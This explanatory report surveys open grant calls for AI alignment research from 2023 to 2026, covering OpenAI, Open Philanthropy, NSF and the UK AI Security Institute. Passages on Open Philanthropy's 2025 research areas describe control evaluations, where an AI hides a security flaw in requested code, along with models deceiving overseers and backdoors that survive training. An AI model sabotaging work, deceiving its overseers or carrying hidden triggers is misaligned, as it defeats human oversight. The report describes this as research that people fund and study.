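# Open grant calls for new alignment research groups, 2023 to 2026

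## What an open grant call is and why alignment funders used them

An open grant call is a public invitation to apply for research money under stated rules. Many funders call this a request for proposals, or RFP. Between 2023 and 2026, the AI company OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several philanthropies ran such calls for AI alignment research. One aim was to attract people who had never worked on alignment and could lead their own research groups.

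Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warned that methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like those rated highly. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* pointed out that this may stop working once people cannot judge the answers, for example when they must decide whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run. Some researchers therefore build AI systems that help people check other AI systems. Others study models' internal workings (interpretability) or search for the rare inputs that make a model misbehave.

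The principal investigator, or PI, leads a funded project and answers for it. The PI chooses the question, writes the proposal, hires and supervises the staff, and reports to the funder. The money usually goes to a host, such as a university or a nonprofit. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK institute required the lead applicant to hold an employment contract with the host, which stops most PhD students from leading a project. The institute also said the agreement would end if the applicant moved to another university.

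### The shortage of research leaders

People who can do the PI's job in alignment are scarce, according to the organisations that try to hire them. MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations said that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others was a major bottleneck. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with enough funding may still be unable to grow. It then hires only people who need little supervision, and the juniors it turns away have fewer places to learn. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reported much the same problem. The supply of juniors, however, keeps rising. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field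 had written about hiring, put the number finishing technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500.

This evidence is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. MATS described its report as a synthesis of impressions, and Zurek noted that the review relied heavily on MATS and a handful of other organisations. The interviews also took place after the earliest calls. In its 2024 report, MATS found that small technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", who run experiments on an existing agenda, while organisations of 10 to 30 staff gave priority to "amplifiers", who manage and support other people's work. The shortage of supervisors is therefore fairly well supported, but Zurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, so that claim is closer to a hunch.

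Funders had a further reason to look to universities. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, argued in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial reasons to fund foundational work that benefits everyone. It called academics "underleveraged". If a grant persuades a statistics professor who already runs a lab of eight people to switch to alignment, the field gains a supervisor at once, whereas a junior researcher would need several years to become one. Much of the hope behind the open calls rests on recruiting supervisors this way, which assumes that skill at leading research carries over from one field to another.

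### The life of a grant

An open grant call sets out the topics, the size of the awards and who may apply. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) covered 21 research areas, with a star on the ones the funder most wanted and a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. (Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025.) Applicants often start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide who may submit a full proposal. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget.

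Funders then review the applications, and the UK institute's procedure is a good example of a careful review. Staff checked each applicant's eligibility, legal status, finances and fraud risk. They scored the EOIs on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals, so that nobody judged one they had helped to write. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60.

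A successful applicant's host signs a funding agreement, which sets the milestones, reports and payment dates. The UK institute pays monthly in arrears, after the group has done the work and reported on it. A large university can cover a few salaries in the meantime, but a new nonprofit may not have the reserves, and the institute would consider an advance payment only in exceptional circumstances.

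Some of the money goes to overhead (also called indirect costs), which is the host's spending on things that projects share, such as offices, accountants and IT. Funders treat overhead differently. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the UK institute, let hosts claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, so a project with £300,000 of salaries could add £60,000. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10% of the whole award, or $100,000 in a grant of $1 million. A low cap leaves more of the grant for research, but the university has to cover the rest of its overhead from other sources.

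Reporting requirements varied between funders. OpenAI wanted a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. The UK institute described monthly calls with the sponsor as typical, required a final report, and could ask for a partial refund if a project failed without good reason. Schmidt Sciences administers the joint call described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and pays for multi-year projects in one-year gifts, each dependent on progress. This lets the funder drop a failing project early, but it can make hiring difficult because some universities will not offer a postdoc a multi-year contract until they hold all the money. In those cases, Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years up front.

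The type of funding also affects what a group can do with an award. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work with an end date, while an organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, including on rent or on ideas that arise after it applies. Most of the alignment calls offered project grants. The UK institute recommended 6 to 24 months for projects and said it did not intend to cover a full four-year PhD, so a PI who recruits a student on such a grant needs a second source of money almost from the start. It also excluded the cost of setting up a new legal entity. Open Philanthropy offered a wider range of funding, including general support for existing research organisations, start-up packages for new academic labs, and seed money for new institutes, though it set a higher bar for the institutes.

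Several funders may also pay into one programme, called a pooled fund. The AI Safety Fund is an example. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* put it at over $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropies. In regranting, a funder gives money to another person or organisation, which then picks the recipients. Open Philanthropy gave the research nonprofit FAR.AI $12 million for regranting, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page.

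### Other ways to spend the money, and the case for a call

A funder can support more alignment research without running a competition. It can hire its own staff. The UK institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to its page on *The Alignment Project*. It can also fund organisations it already knows, or find a promising person and propose a project. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team does some of this. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes pitching potential grantees on neglected work as "active" grantmaking and processing incoming proposals as "passive". A funder can also pay for training. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations, though Zurek thought these figures might overstate how well the average fellowship does.

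Hiring and training are both limited by supervision, since new staff and trainees need someone to guide them. Backing known people has a different weakness. MATS found that hiring managers trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials or even publications. A funder who relies on the same signals will mostly find people their contacts already know.

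An open call lets a funder find people it does not already know. The Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its winners included the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who plan to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. A funder relying on alignment researchers' contacts probably would not have found them. A call also shows how many people want funding, and Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn this.

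An open call can attract a wide pool of applicants and still fund a narrow set of winners. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, counted only 8 countries among the 60 funded projects. Schmidt Sciences' first round, announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), included Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most famous researchers, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who won money from the Alignment Project, had already received a grant from a $15.7 million competition that Open Philanthropy ran in 2021–22.

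### The case against

Reading proposals takes expert time, and alignment has few experts to spare. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the maximum permitted length, the main sections of the 800 EOIs for the Alignment Project would have totaled nearly a million words, and the institute scheduled the first-stage results for one week after the deadline. FAR.AI, citing "limited evaluation capacity", considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. Open calls also take up applicants' time. More than 700 of the proposals to the Alignment Project received no funding, and the institute gave rejected applicants no individual feedback.

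Outsiders may also misunderstand the problem. A good scientist from another field can relabel an existing project, or propose something that sounds like alignment but has little bearing on AI systems that people cannot easily check. In its 2026 call on the science of trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences listed common reasons proposals fail, including benchmarks with no credible argument that they measure what they are supposed to, and vague promises to "explore" a topic when reviewers wanted experiments.

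Funders can reduce this risk by giving applicants a detailed agenda and an expert adviser, but this uses more of the scarce time. They can also insist on a track record. The UK institute told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant expertise and successful work in the field, whereas OpenAI required no alignment experience and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about its topics. Asking for a track record is a sensible way to avoid weak projects, but it screens out some of the people an open call is meant to find. The argument for a call looks strongest when able outsiders lack only money and the funder has enough reviewers to recognise them. By 2025 many funders had money but too few reviewers.

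### The main calls

OpenAI's call, which took applications until 18 February 2024, was the first of those below. Schmidt Sciences ran a separate competition on interpretability in 2026, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised to the university's researchers. "Unpublished" means that the funder's announcement gave no figure. Funders that announced a call before deciding on awards had no count of awards to give yet.

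| Date | Call | Funder | Budget | Grant size | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed February 2024 | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10M | $100,000–$2M; student fellowships of $150,000 | Unpublished in the call |
| Calls in late 2024 | AI Safety Fund, second cohort | Frontier Model Forum members and philanthropies | Over $10M for the whole fund | Unpublished | 11, sharing over $5M |
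| Awards in February 2025 | AI Safety Science, first round | Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Unpublished; average about $370,000 | 27 |
| Closed April 2025 | Technical AI safety research | Open Philanthropy | About $40M | $50,000–$5M | Unpublished in the call |
| Closed September 2025 | The Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15M at launch, later £27M | £50,000–£1M | 60 |
| Closed May 2026 | Science of Trustworthy AI | Schmidt Sciences | Unpublished | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M and above | Unpublished in the call |
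| Closed May 2026 | AI Interpretability | Schmidt Sciences, as listed by UC Santa Cruz | Unpublished | $300,000–$1M | Unpublished in the call |
| Closed August 2026 | Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | Cooperative AI Foundation and four other funders | Unpublished | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | Unpublished in the call |

### What would count as success

The purpose of the calls suggests four tests of a grant's success. The grant should produce a new leader, somebody who did little or no alignment research before and now directs it. The leader's group should persist, meaning that after the first grant ends it still exists, works on alignment and has the same leader. The group should do useful research that other researchers build on or AI developers adopt. Finally, each of these results should have been unlikely without the grant.

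A grant can pass some of these tests and fail others. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, may do valuable work with its award from the Alignment Project, but Bengio was already leading safety research. A newcomer might publish one excellent paper, then go back to their old subject when the money runs out. A group might last for years because the same funder keeps renewing its grant, regardless of the quality of its research.

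The last test, what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual), is the hardest to apply. Reviewers try to choose the applicants most likely to do well, and many of those would have found money elsewhere. LawZero's project aims at a "Scientist AI", and Schmidt Sciences' first round had already funded a project towards a system of that name, so it would be rash to credit either grant with the whole result. A funder could learn more by tracking the applicants it nearly chose. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, and if many of those teams did the same research anyway, the grants to the 60 winners probably changed less than they seem to have.

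## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023–2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023. The call came from its Superalignment team, which it had set up that July to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team lasted ten months, and many of the researchers it funded had probably only just received their money when it ended.

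Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, helped fund the $10 million programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that he was excited to have "made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support. The sum was large for the field at the time. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next-largest philanthropic funder, spent about $30 million.

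### What OpenAI offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Students who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant instead. These terms were far more generous to students than the UK AI Security Institute's later rules.

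A few days before the launch, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. OpenAI then moved that money into the grants programme. The change helped newcomers, because a prize pays only after the research has succeeded, so a lab with no alignment funding would have to find its own money for the work.

The grants were called "fast" because of their timetable. OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It then aimed to complete its checks, sign an agreement and transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. On that schedule, a successful lab would have had its grant by mid-April.

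OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* capped universities' overhead at 10% of direct costs. American research universities often charge federal agencies 50% or more. Before applying, applicants had to confirm that their university would accept the lower rate.

### The research OpenAI wanted

The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalization, on which the Superalignment team released a paper the same day as the call. The team could not yet test how well people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so it used a small AI model to represent the human supervisor and a much larger one to represent the superhuman system.

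In the experiment, researchers first train the small model on a task with known answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The small model then labels new examples, some of them incorrectly, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. Finally, they test the large model against correct answers that were not used in its training. If it has only learned to copy the small model, it will make the same mistakes. If it does better than the small model, the flawed labels have drawn out some ability that the large model already had.

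To measure this, the team also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. It then calculated the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the large model had closed:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap. In the paper, the team trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers where they differed from the supervisor's, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies align their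 models.

A university lab could do this work with only two openly available models of different ability, a set of questions with known answers, and a modest number of processors. OpenAI also published its code so other researchers could start right away.

There are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to people supervising superhuman systems. Human errors may be easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's errors, since the large model has learned from so much human writing. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* listed fixing such mismatches, finding better methods, and explaining when this kind of training should succeed as directions for future work.

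OpenAI also wanted work on interpretability, including an "AI lie detector" that would read a model's internal activity, and on scalable oversight (AI systems that help people check other AI systems). Its longer list included honesty, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes out matches the process that produced its answer. This broad list let machine learning researchers apply with skills they already had, but it also made it easier for them to relabel existing work as alignment research.

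### How applicants won a grant and what they owed

OpenAI asked applicants to keep the main application concrete and short, and to attach anything longer. It asked them to describe their background, what they planned to do and why it mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Applicants also had to submit a budget for each year and a timeline for their milestones.

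Some observers thought the application form should require more. Rintamaki, who wrote a blog post about the programme, wanted it to make applicants think harder about neglected issues. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this would turn a fast programme into "an NIH process", after the US National Institutes of Health, and that the questions should only help the funder find the best applicants quickly. The commenter had a point about the extra time and work, but a short form makes it harder to tell whether a newcomer has understood the problem.

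Besides the quarterly emails and public results, grantees had to send OpenAI a write-up at the end, usually the papers they had written. OpenAI would generally treat university grants as gifts, which usually give the funder less control over the money than research contracts do. It planned to pay some multi-year grants one year at a time, after a light review of progress.

In addition to money, OpenAI planned to offer the winners informal support through office hours and a Slack workspace with its own staff and other alignment researchers. A professor new to alignment could have learned a great deal from regular conversations with people who had worked on it for years, so the programme's value depended partly on those people staying.

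### Who received the money

OpenAI's site for the programme doesn't list the winners or the number of applications, so it doesn't show how selective the call was. The best record of recipients is the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, was required to file. It lists 14 payments labelled "Superalignment Research Grant" to 13 American institutions.

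| Institution | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
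| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

The five largest recipients received 68% of this money. No institution received as much as $1 million, although OpenAI had offered grants of up to $2 million. The larger figures may combine awards to several researchers at one university, so the table does not show the size of a typical grant.

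The return does not name the researchers, but other sources identify some of them. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* announced a $133,000 award to Chien-Ju Ho, an assistant professor of computer science, the exact amount listed in the return. Ho proposed to study how and when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The university compared this to learning chess, where a weak player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games contain positions the weak player will rarely meet. Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, also won a grant.

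EleutherAI, the only recipient in the table that is not a university or research institute, was already working in the field. It is a nonprofit that builds and studies open AI models, and Open Philanthropy had given it $2.6 million for interpretability research a month before OpenAI announced its call. Berkeley also had an established alignment centre, to which Open Philanthropy gave $11 million in 2021, though OpenAI's money may have gone to other people there. It is therefore hard to tell from a list of institutions how many new research leaders the programme created.

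The table accounts for about half of the $10 million. The nonprofit reported no substantial grants to individuals or to recipients abroad, yet OpenAI had invited individuals to apply and offered to pay students directly. OpenAI's for-profit company or Schmidt may have paid these recipients. Some of the remaining money may have been due in later years. The payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania were each exactly $150,000, the value of a student fellowship, so a few fellowships may have gone through universities.

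It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's own. According to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, half or more of it came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. The tax return is consistent with this. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. If Schmidt gave the $5 million, the gift would have covered every payment in the table. The return does not identify the donor, though, so Schmidt's role here is a guess.

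### The end of the Superalignment team

The team started losing people while the call was still under way. William Saunders resigned in February 2024, the month applications closed, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in mid-May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company. Within days, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. All five who left were among the 18 people OpenAI had credited on the announcement of the grants.

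OpenAI seems to have honoured at least the initial grants. If it kept to its timetable, it sent the money about a month before the team disbanded, and the tax return confirms that nearly $5 million reached institutions during 2024. Paying universities by gift probably also helped, because a lab that already had its money did not need OpenAI to approve its next step.

Grants paid annually were at greater risk, because OpenAI had to review progress before releasing the second year's money and the people who had chosen the projects were leaving. The 2024 return cannot show whether those second-year payments were made. The nonprofit's 2025 return should show more, at least for American universities.

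Grantees also lost access to some of the researchers whose advice OpenAI had offered. Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team took up scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Grantees could still have found colleagues interested in this research, but many of them now worked for a competitor of OpenAI.

OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but it never held a second round of the Superalignment Fast Grants. A new lab that relied on the programme would have had to find other funding once its first grant ran out, however good its work was.

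### What OpenAI funded afterwards

Much of OpenAI's later support for outside safety research has gone through other organisations. In 2024 its nonprofit paid $1 million towards the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI later put £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) into the institute's Alignment Project. That is more than all the Superalignment grants in the 2024 tax return combined. Outside programmes benefit grantees because a reorganisation at OpenAI no longer removes the people who manage their grants, but OpenAI gives up some control over which groups receive its money.

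In 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Fellowship. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, it offers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentorship, and is open to people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. The program resembles the 2024 student fellowship more than the grants to labs. A stipend supports one person's research, but a new principal investigator also needs money to hire students and staff. The fellowship could still produce research leaders if its fellows go on to win larger grants.

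OpenAI has also continued to run open calls on other subjects. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the winners of a call on the economic and social effects of AI included the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation.

OpenAI never repeated the alignment call, but not for lack of money. The nonprofit had $14.7 million in assets on its books at the end of 2024, but its stake in the company was worth $130 billion by October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* listed the nonprofit's four programme areas for 2026 as Alzheimer's disease, jobs, community and "AI resilience". The entire Fast Grants budget would be 1% of that $1 billion.

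## Open Philanthropy's calls for technical safety research

Open Philanthropy opened two calls a month before OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants. It was already the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and had run a competition for alignment projects in 2021–22. It also helped pay for a US government programme. In February 2025 it launched a technical call with a planned budget of about $40 million, four times the size of OpenAI's. The earlier programmes were only partly about alignment, but they help explain Open Philanthropy's choices in 2025.

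### The 2023 calls

The two calls of November 2023 were for research on what AI systems can do, not how to align them. Some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at nearly every task within decades, while others thought this prediction greatly overstated AI's abilities. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) invited research that might help settle the disagreement.

The larger call was for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring performance) that test AI agents. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as opening a web page or running a program. Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Anyone could apply, including companies.

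Staff wanted three things from a benchmark. First, it should have construct validity, meaning it measures what its designers intend. A high score in a video game, for example, may reveal little about whether an agent could do an accountant's job. Second, the hardest tasks should be consequential, the kind that take a skilled professional at least a few hours. Third, scores should rise gradually as models improve, because a benchmark on which models jump from 10% to 50% gives little warning. Open Philanthropy would accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty tasks, even if each cost thousands of dollars to run.

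Better measurement might also help companies build powerful AI faster. Open Philanthropy considered this risk and decided the benefits were greater. Cotra wrote about the risk in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023).

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed the benchmark call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. According to its *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the British and American AI safety institutes soon used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for cybersecurity, to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But by early 2025, a model had already matched or exceeded human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Open Philanthropy also went below its advertised minimum, giving the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 towards a benchmark of forecasting ability.

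The second call covered almost any other way to study the effects of language models, including controlled trials of workers' productivity, opinion polls and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. Carnegie Mellon University received $266,805 to build a database of how people use the models, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities received $115,887 for surveys and interviews.

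The narrow benchmark call led to more than twelve times as much funding as the broad one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Open Philanthropy had encouraged applicants to choose the benchmark call and warned that it would reject more of the applications to the broad call. Neither call provides much evidence about whether grants can create new leaders in alignment. Open Philanthropy had ruled out benchmarks that measured models' alignment or values, so a professor could build a new team with a benchmark grant without ever working on alignment.

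### The National Science Foundation's programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research at American universities, so its programmes reach professors who may not think of applying to a philanthropy. In February 2023 it opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. It planned to spend $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if they would also test their methods on a real system.

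Applicants submitted a project description of up to 15 pages, with no shorter first stage. They had to define safety precisely for their chosen system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. An NSF programme officer reviewed each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, and recommended whether to fund it. NSF then sent applicants the experts' reviews with the names removed. Open Philanthropy could watch the process and read the reviews, but NSF made the decisions.

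In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Only two were plainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois. Most of the others were about machines such as self-driving cars, robots and power systems. These are real safety problems, but a method that keeps a car on the road may help little when people cannot judge the quality of an AI system's work.

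NSF had invited research on learning systems of every kind, including those in medicine and finance, but had excluded research on defending them against deliberate attacks. Professors proposed the safety research they already knew how to do. Two years later, Open Philanthropy described what it wanted in far more detail and put research on attacking AI systems at the top of its list.

### The 2025 technical call

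Open Philanthropy lacked both grantmakers and good proposals. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote before the launch that a shortage of staff had held back its grants for a year or two. But when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. An open call could bring in more projects, but it would also give an overstretched team more proposals to review.

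The team planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. It had made $40 million in grants in all of 2024, according to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). Jake Mendel, one of the team's grantmakers, had moved there from research about a year earlier.

Applicants began with the 300-word expression of interest and could send several for different projects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept the money. Staff asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. A short video call was usually enough to complete the review for a small grant, while applicants for larger grants had to answer the staff's main doubts.

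The schedule soon slipped. At launch, Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of an application, but it later counted the two months from the full proposal instead. After the April deadline, it warned that first replies would be slower than usual because most staff had moved on to later stages. It kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to revise their applications. The chance to revise probably helped newcomers most, since they were more likely to describe a good idea badly.

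Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. At the small end, researchers could request credits to use commercial AI models, and staff hoped to approve these requests faster than others. Projects would typically last six months to two years.

Open Philanthropy offered general support and seed money for nonprofits, as well as start-up packages for academics. New professors and researchers still looking for a faculty job could apply for the packages, which were the part of the call best suited to creating new leaders. A new professor has to choose a field, recruit students and buy equipment at about the same time, so money at that point can shape the lab for years. An established professor with a two-year project grant can more easily treat alignment as a sideline.

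### The 21 research areas

Staff grouped the areas into five clusters, with eight starred favourites and three areas held to a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Attacking AI systems to find and fix failures |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Studying whether models deceive their overseers |
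| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to explain, predict or change its behaviour |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Building theories that predict behaviour |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clarifying the risks, or inventing new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

Control evaluations, one of the favourites, test whether people could safely use an AI system that was trying to sabotage them. A blue team of researchers designs a way for the system to do useful work under supervision, perhaps with a second AI checking its output. A red team then decides how the system will behave and tries to make it cause harm before the blue team catches it. For instance, the system might write the code a software company asked for but hide a security flaw in it. If a strong red team keeps failing, the blue team has some reason to trust its safeguards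 even if it cannot tell whether the AI is aligned.

Open Philanthropy also starred research on estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100 million conversations. A developer who tests it on a million conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. But if the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, the disaster will happen about once a day. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that use knowledge of how the model works internally to estimate such small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur.

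The first area on the list covered inputs that make a model pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a companion guide to the areas, required the model to pursue the goal competently, so a simple mistake or an invented fact did not count. Staff preferred cases where nobody meant to cause the misbehaviour, because they cared more about accidents than about attacks by users.

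The guide also offered projects that a newcomer could start fairly quickly. One was to repeat an earlier experiment on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Researchers had found that training a model against attacks failed to remove its backdoor and sometimes made the problem worse, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether another team would get the same result. This is a good first project because the question is clear and either answer would be useful.

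### How staff chose the areas and judged proposals

Open Philanthropy's staff drew up the list with help from technical advisers. According to MATS's description of a placement with the team, such work usually involves long literature reviews and conversations with many outside experts. For the 2023 benchmark call, staff also showed a draft to outsiders, including the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Percy Liang. These people gave advice, but staff made the grant decisions.

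The team relies heavily on its members' own opinions of a project, and often of a whole research agenda, according to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). At that point the team had three grantmakers, fewer people than NSF could have assigned to a single application, and they were setting aside promising proposals because they had no time to investigate them.

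A small team can talk with applicants and fund something more ambitious than they requested, which a panel scoring the original request cannot do. According to Mendel, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, which works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both founders told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

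This is rare evidence about what would have happened without a grant, but it is the founders' account, relayed by their funder in a post meant to recruit grantmakers. The grant also seems to predate the 2025 call. Theorem shows what an attentive grantmaker can do with one applicant, but three people probably could not give the same attention to everyone who answered an open call.

Staff who help to shape a proposal may also find it harder to turn down, which is why the UK AI Security Institute used a separate panel for its final decisions. Personal ties are another difficulty in a small field. Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call cited tasks from the evaluation group METR as an example of eligible work, and disclosed that Cotra was married to Paul Christiano, who had founded the centre where METR began. Disclosure lets readers judge such a connection, but an outside panel could have taken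 the decision away from the people involved.

### What is known about the awards

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people applied to the 2025 call, how many grants it made, how much it spent on them or what share went to new groups. The team's overall spending rose steeply. Mendel expected it to exceed $140 million in 2025, and MATS later put it above $150 million. These totals include general support for established organisations such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research, so they do not show whether spending on the call reached $40 million.

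A few recipients have announced their own awards. TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, reported that Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science there, had won two grants from the call. One was to study AI agents that operate a computer and may act against a user's wishes even when the request is harmless, which is close to the accidental misbehaviour at the top of Open Philanthropy's list. The other was to study the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A.

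Sun had already begun to move into the field before she received the Open Philanthropy grants. Earlier in 2025, according to Granted AI, Schmidt Sciences had given her money to defend the same kind of agent against attacks. The later grants may have helped her do more of this work. Open Philanthropy's records don't always show which grants came from the call. In mid-2025, for example, it listed $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin without specifying in that entry whether this was one of them.

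In a comment on the post, one of Mendel's colleagues made the strongest claim about new researchers: that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If this is right, the team has done much of what an open call is supposed to do. However, the colleague named none of the researchers and was also urging readers to apply for jobs on the team.

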